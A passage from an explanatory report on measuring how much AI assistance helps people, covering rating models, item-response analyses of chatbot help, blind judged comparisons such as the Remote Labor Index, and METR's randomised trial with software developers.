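\text{habituation:}\quad \Delta &= Y(1,1) - Y(0,1), & \text{skilling:}\quad \lambda &= Y(1,0) - Y(0,0).
\end{aligned}$$

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. The rating model with a single uplift τ assumes that past use makes no difference, which sets habituation and skilling to zero.

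Suppose that a group of chess players would perform as follows after two months:

| AI in earlier games | AI in this game | Performance in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1,500 |
| No | Yes | 1,600 |
| Yes | Yes | 1,570 |
| Yes | No | 1,480 |

The AI adds 100 points when people first use it. With regular use the benefit shrinks to 70 points, which is the global effect, perhaps because people stop checking the AI's advice. The skilling effect is −20 points, since regular users play slightly worse without the AI than if they had never had it. Studies of training, such as those in chess and Go, are mainly about the skilling effect.

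A common shortcut is to test people who already use the AI regularly, both with and without it. This gives yet another figure, 1,570 − 1,480 = 90 points. Part of that difference arises because regular use has harmed their unassisted play, so an AI that makes people dependent on it would look more useful in such a test.

Tossing a coin before every game to decide who gets the AI works well in a short trial, but it has a similar problem if past use affects later games. By the end of two months, everyone would have had the AI in about half of their games. If the effects of past use grow in proportion to the number of assisted games, the assisted games would average 1,585 and the unassisted ones 1,490, giving an estimate of 95 points, well above the global effect of 70.

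Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design. Some people always have the AI and some never do. Others start without it and receive it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. A five-week trial has ten groups. In week three, the people who have not yet had the AI serve as the comparison group for two estimates. Comparing them with people who have just received it gives the immediate effect, and comparing them with people who have just lost it gives the skilling effect.

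The design needs many participants because each start or stop date has its own group. A small trial meant only to estimate the global effect would do better to give half the participants the AI throughout and the other half none. The proposal also covers only algorithms that stay the same during the trial and give a single recommendation. A chatbot whose developer updates it halfway through would not meet the first condition, though the four effects would still be worth distinguishing.

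Head-to-head games break another of the design's assumptions, that one person's result does not depend on whether other people have the AI. A chess player's score falls when the opponent gets help. The experimenter can solve this by having everyone play fixed programs, or by including both players' assistance in the rating model.

### Anchors, changing abilities and randomised order

Fixed anchors are the most direct remedy for drift. A chess program can serve as one for years if nobody updates it or moves it to a faster computer. Its displayed rating may still change. *Who Benefits from AI?* notes that the ratings of bots on Lichess vary slightly with their results even when the programs stay the same.

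People may still learn the weaknesses of one program, especially if it always plays the same way. Using several programs, and keeping one back until the end, would show whether the improvement carries over to an unfamiliar opponent. Judging every move with the same version of an engine, as in the studies of elite chess and Go, also provides an anchor.

Another remedy is to let each player's ability change over time in the rating model. A simple version assumes that ability follows a random walk,

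$$\theta_{i,t+1} = \theta_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}, \qquad \varepsilon_{i,t} \sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where t counts weeks and σ sets how much a player's ability θ typically changes from one week to the next. Glickman's rating systems use a similar idea. The model can follow fast learners without forgetting their earlier games, so it reduces the damage that they do to other people's ratings.

Like a running rating, the model does not detect any improvement that everyone shares. It can also count uplift as learning. If a player gets the AI in week five and keeps it, a model with σ set at 50 Elo points will treat much of a sudden 100-point gain as an ordinary change in ability. With σ at 10 points, it will attribute most of the gain to the AI. The trial needs people who start using the AI at different times, or a group who never get it, so that the estimate doesn't depend on the choice of σ.

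Randomising the order of the conditions keeps practice from biasing the estimated effect of the AI. Suppose people improve by 80 points between two sessions and the AI adds 34, the sizes found in the fact-checking study. If everyone works alone first and with the AI second, the AI appears to add 114 points. If everyone works in the opposite order, it appears to subtract 46. With half the people in each order, the average is 34, which is correct. Question-answering experiments also have order effects and need the same precaution.

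This works only if using the AI in the first session does not affect how people perform without it in the second. If using the AI first lowers their unassisted performance by 20 points, the average rises to 44. The experimenter could detect this by having another group work alone in both sessions and comparing their second session with that of the people who used the AI first. Such a group may be hard to recruit in some professions, since some software developers are now unwilling to work without AI.

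## Experiments that estimate ability with and without AI

Item response models can estimate a person's ability both alone and with AI. In the most detailed analysis of this kind, Riedl and Weidmann found that people with less ability gained more from AI. If this also happens in games, adding the same number of rating points to every assisted player would be a mistake.

Riedl and Weidmann analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to 396 questions. The data come from an earlier experiment, *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which asked people to answer three multiple-choice questions alone and then nine with a chatbot. Each person got questions in mathematics, physics or moral reasoning and earned ten cents per correct answer. The experiment randomly assigned people to GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and randomly determined whether they could use the chatbot immediately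 or had to answer each question alone first.

### Solo and collaborative ability

The main model gives each person two abilities:

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \begin{cases} \operatorname{logit}^{-1}(\theta_i - \beta_j) & \text{alone,}\\[4pt] \operatorname{logit}^{-1}\big(\kappa_i - (\beta_j + \gamma_j)\big) & \text{with AI.} \end{cases}$$

Here θ is person i's ability alone and κ is their ability with AI. This κ is not the handicap coefficient from the earlier rating model. Question j has difficulty β for people working alone and β + γ for people with AI, because AI makes some questions much easier and barely helps with others. The function logit⁻¹ turns log-odds into a probability. If β and γ are both zero, someone with θ = 0.2 and κ = 1.4 has a 55% chance of answering correctly alone and an 80% chance with AI. The difference κ − θ is that person's uplift, here 1.2 logits or about 208 Elo points.

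For someone who starts at the average solo score of 55.5%, the model's average gains of 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama equal about 197 and 121 Elo points. (Riedl and Weidmann's project page still shows gains of 29 and 23 percentage points, from an earlier version of the analysis.)

The people who had to answer alone first provide a more direct comparison, because they answered each question twice. Chang and colleagues report that, after using the AI, these people corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

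The correlation between solo and collaborative ability was 0.34, with a 95% range of 0.15 to 0.54. People who did well alone tended to do well with AI too, but the ranking changed considerably.

AI also narrowed the differences in ability between people. The standard deviation of ability fell by about 35%, from 205 Elo points when people worked alone to 132 when the same people used AI. Riedl and Weidmann say that the gap between the best and worst users shrank by 59%, but that is the fall in variance, from 1.39 to 0.58. Variance is in squared units, so a gap in ratings corresponds to the standard deviation instead.

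### Why one uplift figure is not enough

Another version of the model includes the AI's own accuracy on each question. In this version, an extra logit of solo ability is worth only 0.46 logits when the person has AI, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 0.77. (The correlation and variances above imply an even smaller value, about 0.22.) In the notation of the rating model, a player's uplift τ then depends on solo ability:

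$$\tau_i = \bar{\tau} - 0.54\,(\theta_i - \bar{\theta}),$$

where the bars mark averages across players.

Suppose two players are rated 1,700 and 1,500 without AI, and AI adds 150 points for a player rated 1,600. The stronger player gains 96 points and the weaker one gains 204, so the gap between them falls from 200 points to 92. The table shows the errors in a model that gives every player the same uplift of 150 points.

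| Game | Stronger player's score, single uplift | Stronger player's score, unequal uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Both have AI | 76% | 63% |
| Only the stronger player has AI | 88% | 85% |
| Only the weaker player has AI | 57% | 49% |

The error is largest in games where both players have AI. In the last row, the single figure still makes the stronger player the favourite, although AI has made the players equal.

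The average uplift in a trial would also depend on who took part. With the same AI, it would be 204 points for players rated 1,500 and 96 points for players rated 1,700. On this line, the uplift reaches zero at a rating of about 1,880, but the line may not stay straight that far.

Ratings measure ability relative to luck, so a smaller gap with AI could mean either that people's skills have become more alike or that their results depend more on luck, such as whether the chatbot happens to answer correctly that time.

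Solo ability predicts only part of a person's uplift. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that someone whose ability with AI is one standard deviation above what their solo ability predicts performs 0.65 logits (113 Elo points) better with AI. In the example, a 1,700-rated player with this extra ability would gain 209 points, slightly more than a typical 1,500-rated player would. The extra ability was worth more on questions that the AI tended to get right, so it does not consist mainly of correcting the AI's mistakes. Solo ability was worth no more on those questions than on others.

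### Copying the AI's answer

Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, which they define broadly. A stricter standard requires people with AI to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. Whether they did depends on how one tests the AI. GPT-4o scored 71% and Llama 39% on a test that required the models to reply with a single letter, without first working through the problem. Chang and colleagues also let the models answer freely, as they would in a conversation. The table averages the published results for each subject over all 396 questions.

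| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, single-letter answers | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, free answers | 87% | 64% |
| People alone | 58% | 61% |
| People with immediate access to AI | 78% | 69% |
| People with AI, after answering alone | 78% | 73% |

GPT-4o answering freely did about 9 percentage points better than the people who used it, so there was no synergy in the strict sense. People with Llama beat both Llama alone and people alone, but this comes from combining the subjects, since people were much better than Llama at moral reasoning and Llama was better at physics and mathematics. Compared with whichever was better in each subject, people with Llama scored about 1 point lower if they had immediate access and 2 points higher if they answered alone first.

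People did worse than GPT-4o alone partly because they often left out information it needed. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly by itself but that people using it got wrong. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, so in most of them the person had no correct answer to copy.

If people had copied the AI blindly, they should have gained nothing on questions that it could not solve. Riedl and Weidmann found a gain of 0.80 logits (139 Elo points) on these questions, compared with 243 Elo points on the others. People who gained a lot on one set also tended to gain a lot on the other. However, they used the single-letter test to decide which questions the AI could not solve. Llama's accuracy rose from 39% to 64% when it could answer freely, so it must have been able to solve many of these questions in conversation.

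Better evidence comes from cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's expected answer was right, but not both. Someone who kept their own answer 70% of the time, regardless of who was right, would keep 70% of their own correct answers and accept 30% of the AI's correct answers. These rates add up to 100%, and they would do so however often the person kept their own answer, as long as the choice didn't depend on who was right. The actual rates added up to 147%, so people could partly tell who was right.

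There is also some evidence that people and AI found answers together. On questions that both would probably have got wrong alone, and using the AI's free answers as the benchmark, people with AI did 4.6 percentage points better than if they had always relied on the more accurate of the two (95% range 0.9 to 8.1). But this gain could come from choosing well between two answers. If a person has a 40% chance of being right, the AI has a 30% chance, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right 58% of the time. Riedl and Weidmann report results better than perfect choice between the two answers would give only for people who were one standard deviation better than average at working with AI, and the margin is uncertain.

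Most often, people improved simply by adopting a correct answer from the AI. In a pilot, Chang and colleagues checked 66 cases where a person had replaced a wrong answer with a right one after using the AI. In 63, the new answer was the one the AI had given. People evidently judged the AI's answers before accepting them, and sometimes had to ask better questions to get them, but they rarely found the right answer without the AI.

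### Advice without a conversation

Riedl and Weidmann also applied their approach to a negative control, an experiment in which people could not converse with the AI, so there should be no gain from conversation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that experiment. People judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, often with an explanation, but could not ask it anything. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

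The new analysis covers 65,840 answers from 1,621 people. The table separates the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The last column shows how accurate the AI would have to be for the gains and losses to cancel out, assuming people trusted it just as much.

| Task | AI's accuracy | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Accuracy for zero uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
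| Book reviews | 84% | +6.3 points | −10.9 points | 63% |
| Beer reviews | 84% | +11.3 points | −13.2 points | 54% |
| LSAT questions | 65% | +24.7 points | −14.2 points | 37% |

People with AI did worse than people alone on all 23 questions that the AI got wrong. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that their method does not automatically find synergy, and that the gains on "unsolvable" questions in the chatbot experiment came from real collaboration.

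The first conclusion is reasonable, but the contrast between the two experiments is weaker than it looks. In Bansal's data, "wrong" means the AI showed the person a wrong answer, but in the chatbot data, "unsolvable" means the model usually failed a single-letter test. It may well have given the person the right answer in conversation. People could therefore have gained on those questions only because the conversation let the AI work through the problem.

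The negative control also shows how much the definition of synergy matters. In Bansal's experiment, people with AI scored 3.5 to 4.9 points higher on all three tasks than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. This is synergy in the strict sense, which people using GPT-4o did not achieve. The people in Bansal's experiment achieved it by accepting the AI's answers more often when it was right than when it was wrong. For the LSAT, however, Riedl and Weidmann found that the advantage might disappear with a different set of questions.

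People also differed in how readily they deferred to the AI. Someone who usually defers will have a large uplift with an accurate AI and a negative one with an inaccurate AI, so their uplift depends partly on how often the AI is right on the questions in the trial.

### Weaknesses of the design

Everyone in the chatbot experiment began by working alone, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. Riedl and Weidmann checked this using the participants who also answered their later questions alone before using the AI. These participants did slightly worse alone in the later phase, which suggests tiredness, so the study may have slightly underestimated the benefit of AI. This is a good check, although randomising the order would have been better.

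The small number of solo questions is a more serious problem. Someone with a 50% chance on each of three questions gets all three right or all three wrong a quarter of the time. An ability estimate from three such questions has a standard error of about 200 Elo points, which is as large as the typical difference between people. In a naive analysis, anyone who was unlucky on the solo questions would seem to gain a lot from AI, so AI would appear to narrow the gap between people even if it helped everyone by the same amount.

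Riedl and Weidmann reply that their model pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, and that they draw conclusions only about the whole group. Their results barely changed when they made different prior assumptions. When they repeated the analysis with people who had six solo questions, solo and collaborative ability were still distinct, but the correlation between them rose from 0.34 to 0.64. For comparison, estimates of solo ability from two separate sets of solo questions had a correlation of 0.82. Having more questions may have revealed a closer link between the two abilities. Answering alone first may also have created one, since people may be reluctant to give up an answer they have already chosen. The conclusion that the abilities differ seems safe, but 0.34 is a rough estimate of their correlation.

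Nobody can score more than 100%, so the best people had less room to improve. Riedl and Weidmann accept that this explains part of the equalising effect. Working in logits instead of percentages helps, but nine questions cannot reliably distinguish a person with a 95% chance on each from one with a 99% chance. Guessing has the opposite effect, because with four options a person who knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right, which hides some of the difference between people working alone. Head-to-head matches have an advantage here because the experimenter can always find a stronger opponent or add a handicap.

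Other evidence suggests that a ceiling is not the whole explanation. In the experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people with less education scored 0.548 standard deviations below people with more education when neither group had AI. Access to AI closed about three-quarters of this gap, and the task showed no strong ceiling or floor effects.

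Multiple-choice questions are also unlike most work. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge this and say that AI could widen differences between people in open-ended tasks, where there is no maximum score. Participants could not paste the question into the chat, because Chang and colleagues wanted to imitate someone who has a question in mind and has to put it into words. But many people who use AI at work have a document they can paste, and they might score closer to the 87% that GPT-4o got on its own.

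GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, and much stronger models are now available. Riedl and Weidmann expect better AI to make collaborative skill more valuable, because in their data the skill was worth more on questions where the AI was accurate. That prediction seems doubtful for questions like the ones in their experiment. If a model answers nearly all of them correctly, people only need to ask the question properly and accept the answer, so the differences between people should shrink. The prediction is more plausible for long projects, where even a strong AI needs direction, but the experiment did not include any.

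### Who gains the most

Riedl and Weidmann suggest that people who work well with AI are good at inferring what it knows and what they need to tell it, a kind of skill psychologists call theory of mind. A language model scored each person's messages for signs of this skill. People with higher scores tended to perform better with AI, but the link between scores and solo performance was too uncertain to confirm.

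As a check, Riedl and Weidmann used another language model to make 12,000 pairwise choices between conversations, then converted those choices into Elo ratings for the people who had written the messages. These ratings ranged from 1,164 to 1,793 and broadly agreed with the direct scores.

It is less clear that theory of mind causes the better results. The theory-of-mind scores come from the same messages that produced the AI's answers, so they may partly measure how clearly people write. "Hello" and "thanks" count as signs of theory of mind under the scoring instructions, though a narrower measure without such courtesies gave a similar result.

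A different explanation is that people benefit from knowing their own ability. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. A randomly chosen two-thirds of the participants also saw an AI's estimate for half the photographs. They knew the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

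The experiment measured ability as the share of photographs a person judged correctly without AI, and calibration by how closely the person's average confidence matched that share. Someone who is 80% confident on average but right only 65% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Almost 80% of people were overconfident, and the average excess was 10.6 points.

AI raised accuracy from 65.5% to 72.4%, a gain of about 56 Elo points. The table shows the estimated gains in percentage points for people one standard deviation above or below average in ability and calibration.

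| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 7 | 10 |
| High ability | 3 | 5 |

People who had low ability and knew it gained the most from AI. Overconfident people gained less, mainly because they ignored the AI when it was right. In the online appendix, Caplin and colleagues report that AI raised accuracy by 13.6 points on photographs where the AI was right and lowered accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was wrong, much as in Bansal's data. Even with AI, 68% of people did worse than they would have by copying it.

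This design avoids several problems of the chatbot experiment. Each person judged 80 photographs without AI, blocks with and without AI alternated, and a control group never had AI. The estimated effects of ability and calibration on the gains also grew when the researchers corrected for measurement error. However, the AI gave only a percentage, so the experiment could not measure skill in conversation.

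In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) found further evidence that working with AI is a separate skill. They randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either traditional resources or a language model. Skill in getting answers from the AI and checking them predicted who gained from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked this skill gained little or did worse, so AI does not always help the weakest most.

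Caplin and colleagues also estimated how calibration affects inequality. AI reduced the gap in predicted accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles from 5.8 points to 3.9. According to their model, the gap would have fallen to 2.3 points if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. But the experiment did not change anyone's calibration. Well-calibrated people may differ in other ways that help them use AI, in which case teaching people to judge their own ability would reduce the gap by less than the model estimates.

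## Blind comparison of finished work by judges

Reports and floor plans have no single right answer, but a judge can look at two of them and choose the better one. That choice is a paired comparison, so a rating model can use it even though the people who did the work never competed.

In a trial of AI assistance, the experimenter gives many people the same briefs and decides at random who may use the AI. Judges then compare one assisted and one unassisted piece of work for the same brief and choose the better one without knowing which is which. If they prefer the assisted work 64% of the time, the uplift is about 100 Elo points. A Bradley-Terry model can be used to rate the two conditions, or to rate each person separately if everyone produces several pieces.

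Judges can compare the same piece with many others, but each reuse adds less information than a comparison between new pieces would. Ten assisted reports and ten unassisted ones allow 100 different pairings, and one unusually good report affects ten of them. The margin of error therefore has to account for the number of reports as well as the number of choices. Analysts usually estimate it by drawing many random samples of the people or projects, refitting the rating model to each sample, and measuring how much the ratings vary.

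### Freelance work by AI agents

The *Remote Labor Index* applies paired comparison to 240 freelance projects, including animated advertisements, architectural plans and 3D models of jewellery. Each project comes with a brief, any input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours.

To compare two AI agents, judges look at both agents' work in random order, with the professional's work beside it as a reference. They judge which agent's work is closer to what a reasonable client would accept and which has higher overall quality, and they can answer "tie" to either question. Acceptability decides the result unless both agents completed the project, in which case quality does. Two judges assess each pair, and a third breaks any deadlock. If all three give different answers, the result is a tie, which counts as half a win for each agent.

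The researchers compared every pair of agents on at least 10 projects, with a median of 25. For a single pair of evenly matched agents, 25 comparisons without ties would give a 95% margin of error of ±136 Elo points. The fitted ratings are more precise because the fit also uses each agent's results against all the others. The researchers shifted the scale so that the professionals' work is rated 1,000.

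The benchmark's main figure is the automation rate rather than this score. The automation rate is the share of projects on which judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, so a tie counts as a full success. The table shows both measures for the agents tested at the benchmark's launch in 2025. The last column is the expected score against the professional according to the Elo formula.

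| Agent | Elo score | Automation rate | Expected score against the professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 509 | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| Grok 4 | 468 | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| ChatGPT agent | 454 | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 441 | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 436 | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 411 | 0.8% | 3.3% |

The automation rates hardly distinguish these agents, since 2.5% of the 240 projects is six projects and 0.8% is two. The Elo scores can show differences between agents that nearly always fail, because judges can say which agent's work came closer to succeeding.

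The distance from the human baseline is less reliable. The paper calls the two measures fully compatible, but every expected score in the table is higher than the automation rate, even though the automation rate counts ties in the agents' favor. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would match the professionals' average result, however it weighted the pairs. Another step in the calculation presumably moved the agents' ratings closer to the human baseline. For Manus, a success rate of 2.5% implies a gap of at least 636 points, not the published 491.

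Automation rates have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update, gives a rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic presented on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reached 41.3%. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists this figure beside 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

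Part of the rise since 2025 comes from giving the agents more resources. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project. In the July tests, Fable 5 could spend $150 and take up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticised its drafts.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, gives no confidence intervals for automation rates. If the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, the margin of error for Fable 5.2's 41.3% would be about ±6 percentage points. Converting the rate into a rating adds a larger uncertainty, because the rate counts wins and ties together. Fable 5.2 would be 61 Elo points below the professionals if all its successes were outright wins, and 234 points below if they were all ties.

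### Adding people who use AI

An automation rate of 41.3% shows how often an AI agent could replace the freelancer, but not how much it would help one. Measuring that takes a group of freelancers with AI, compared with freelancers without it. Keeping the AI alone as a third competitor would also reveal synergy. Three invented results show the difference:

| People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Uplift | Synergy |
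|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,080 | 80 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,080 | 80 | −70 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 960 | −40 | −40 |

Freelancers gain the same amount from the AI in the first two rows. But in the second, a client who cared only about quality would get better work from the AI alone.

The trial has to commission new work for both groups instead of using the benchmark's existing human work as the unassisted group. The researchers selected those deliverables because they met the brief, so they are probably better than a typical new attempt. Suppose newly hired freelancers score 40% against them without AI and 50% with it. The AI has then raised their rating by 70 Elo points, but comparing only the assisted freelancers with the old work would suggest no uplift. At the original prices, one new set covering all the projects would cost about $144,000, so most trials would have to use a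 selection of them.

In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison of work by AI models instead of people. They asked 105 computer scientists to compare research proposals in more than 6,000 blind pairings. For each task, all the systems that wrote proposals worked from the same titles and abstracts. The model DeepSeek V3.2 was rated about 1,100 by itself and 1,277 inside AI-Researcher, a framework that organises the model's reasoning and revisions. That 177-point gain means judges should prefer the framework's proposals over the model's own about 73% of the time, with ties counted as half. All the other frameworks tested with DeepSeek V3.2 lowered its rating, so judged comparisons can also detect help that makes the work worse.

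### Comparative judgement in randomised trials

Education researchers have used judged comparisons, which they call comparative judgement, to measure the results of randomised trials. The method relies on an old finding in psychology that people are better at comparing two things than at scoring one against criteria. In *Measuring Conceptual Understanding*, Jones, Inglis and colleagues first tried it on open-ended mathematics tests taken by 108 school pupils and undergraduates. Experts saw two students' answers at a time and chose the one that showed better understanding. The resulting scores correlated with established tests of the same concepts and with the students' general achievement in mathematics.

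The first trial compared two programs for teaching algebra, Grid Algebra and MiGen. *Measuring conceptual understanding in randomised controlled trials* (Jones, Bisson and colleagues, 2019) reports results for 188 pupils from four English primary schools. After the lessons, the pupils took a standard algebra test and an open-ended test, which experts judged by comparing pairs of answers. The Grid Algebra group did better on both. The open-ended test took far less work to design, because nobody had to write and validate a mark scheme.

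The gap between the groups was larger on the judged test. The two tests also had different questions, so the larger gap does not show that judging is more sensitive than marking.

In the second trial, 189 pupils aged 15 and 16 learned calculus either from real-world examples such as accelerating cars or from symbols and graphs alone. Neither the judged test nor the standard test showed a difference between the groups. The two tests led to the same conclusion in each trial, which is good evidence that the judges responded to understanding and not just to neat presentation.

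An AI trial is harder to judge fairly because the AI may write much of the work that the judges see, and they may recognise its writing. The algebra programs taught the pupils but did not write their answers.

### Recognising and favouring AI work

A preference for AI style would act like White's first-move advantage in chess. If judges' liking for a chatbot's polished prose adds 40 Elo points, and the AI's improvement to the substance adds 60, the estimated uplift will be 100. More judges and more comparisons won't separate the two effects, because the style is present whenever AI is used. A prejudice against AI would bias the estimate downwards in the same way.

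The main remedy is blinding. Chen and colleagues hid the identity of each system and put the two proposals in random positions, which prevents judges from rewarding a famous name or favouring whichever proposal they read first. The automation rate lacks this protection because judges know which work is the professional's. Their training also draws attention to common AI faults, such as nonsensical text in images. To keep the standard equal, they are instructed to forgive an AI for any minor omission that the professional also made.

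The benchmark's researchers re-examined 50 random comparisons for unfair rejections and found none. With a sample this small, the true share could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best automation rate at the time. If the re-examiners also knew which side was human, they could have shared the judges' prejudice.

Work can still have a recognisable style after names and file data are removed. An experimenter can test the blinding by asking people to guess which work involved AI. A separate group should make these guesses, because judges who have just chosen a winner may assume that either the better or the worse work came from the AI. If the guesses are right about half the time, the blinding has worked.

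If they are right much more often, the experimenter could add a condition in which people work alone and an AI then changes only the wording. If this edited work beats the original by 40 points and fully assisted work beats the original by 100, wording alone can account for up to 40 points of the uplift. Whether to subtract those points depends on what the experiment is meant to measure. Better wording is a real benefit in an advertisement, but it shouldn't make an engineering calculation look more accurate.

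### Longer work

Length may also impress judges, and an AI makes it easy to write more. The simplest remedy is to give everyone the same tight limit on pages, slides or minutes of video. If all the work comes close to the limit, length can't explain which side wins.

Where a length limit would be unnatural, the analyst can add the difference in length to the rating model, as with a handicap. Estimating the effect of length requires pairs in which both sides had the AI or neither did. If judges choose the longer of two unassisted reports 56% of the time when it is twice as long, doubling the length adds about 42 Elo points. If the assisted reports were typically twice as long as the unassisted ones, the analyst could then subtract 42 from an uplift of 100.

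This correction can easily remove too much. Longer unassisted reports may win because their authors worked harder, and an assisted report may be longer because it covers something the other one missed. It is best, then, to report the uplift both with and without the correction. The page limit also hides any benefit of being able to do more.

### Disagreement between judges

Experts often disagree about open-ended work. In Chen and colleagues' study, two researchers who judged the same pair of proposals agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. The *Remote Labor Index* reports 56.9% agreement for comparisons between AI agents, where judges choosing at random among three answers would agree 33% of the time. In most of these disagreements, one judge called a tie and the other picked a winner. Judges chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time.

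Judges agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an AI's work matched the professional's, but this is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it looks, because nearly all the AI work was failing when the researchers measured it. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as AI work improves.

Disagreement also makes the uplift look smaller. Suppose a perfect judge would prefer the assisted work with probability p, and a real judge makes the wrong choice with probability e. The observed share is then

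$$p_{\text{observed}} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e.$$

If the assisted work is better in 76% of comparisons (p = 0.76), the true uplift is 200 Elo points. A single judge who makes the wrong choice 20% of the time (e = 0.2) prefers the assisted work in only 66% of comparisons, which gives an estimated uplift of 112 points. A majority of three such judges makes the wrong choice 10% of the time if their errors are independent, which raises the estimate to 152. Two trials of the same work can therefore report different uplifts if one uses more judges per comparison, just as the rating gap between two chess players is larger when it is calculated from the winners of longer matches.

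The experimenter can correct for this by having two judges assess some of the same pairs. Judges with an error rate of 0.2 would agree 68% of the time, so the experimenter can use the agreement rate to estimate e, and then p. The correction is rough because judges make more errors on close pairs than on obvious ones, but it gives an idea of how much the errors have shrunk the measured uplift.

A ranking can be stable even when individual verdicts vary. When Chen and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random half of their judges, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.980 with the full ranking. Dropping one research field at a time gave 0.998. These correlations are somewhat inflated because each smaller sample is part of the full one. They also measure only the order of the systems, not the distances between them. They are still good evidence that no small group of judges determined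 the result, though the test would not detect a bias that all the judges share.

### Attractive but wrong

One of the freelance projects asked for a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. According to the Center for AI Safety, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. A judge who looked only at the picture would have missed this, so judges need the underlying files and enough time to open them. In the original tests, they spent an average of 17 minutes on each comparison between two agents.

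Anthropic's figures for AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, suggest that ratings can differ considerably between models that meet a checklist almost equally well. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored between 61.2% and 61.8% against a rubric, a list of requirements for the work, but their Elo ratings were 1,800, 1,669 and 1,611 respectively. The gap between the highest and lowest ratings implies that Opus 5.5 would win about 75% of comparisons with Gemini.

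An overall judgement can be a better measure than a rubric. In early trials for the *Remote Labor Index*, some work met every listed requirement but was still below professional standards, especially in design, so the researchers adopted overall judgements. When two agents are compared, quality still decides the result only if both completed the project. This prevents failed work from winning because it looks better, as long as judges can recognise the failure.

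An experimenter can separately check any parts of the work that have a right answer, for example by running a program's tests or recalculating a budget. The education trials similarly added a standard test for pupils. If the AI raises the judged rating but not the number of correct results, the uplift is probably in presentation. Research proposals are harder to check because their value depends on experiments that nobody has done yet, so Chen and colleagues' ratings measure how promising the ideas look to experts.

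AI judges would be much cheaper than experts, but they are not yet a safe replacement. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match the human acceptance rate of 3.3% for four earlier agents. On newer agents it was far too generous:

| Agent | Human judges | Automated judge | Error in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 206 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 162 |

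The last column treats each accepted project as a win. The automated judge still ranked the agents in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.90, but an uplift estimate depends on the size of the gap. Errors this large could mask a real gain of 100 points or produce a false one. An experimenter using an automated judge should have people assess a random sample of both the assisted and unassisted work from the same trial, because a judge adjusted on older work may misjudge the two groups by different amounts.

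## Randomised trials that measure time saved or tasks completed

Most randomised trials of AI assistance measure how long people took, or how many of them succeeded, and compare those who could use AI with those who could not. These trials have no judges or opponents.

### METR's trials with software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known of these trials, in which AI made programmers slower. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial in the first half of 2025 with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use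 AI. The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

When developers could use AI, tasks took 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of time:

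$$\log T = \alpha + \beta a + \delta \log F + \varepsilon.$$

Here T is the time a task took, a equals 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is noise. The ratio of the time with AI to the time without it is e^β, so a β of 0.174 means tasks took 19% longer with AI. The forecast adjusts for the difficulty of the task, much as a rating model adjusts for the strength of an opponent. Without this adjustment, tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, partly because the tasks randomly assigned to the AI condition were slightly harder.

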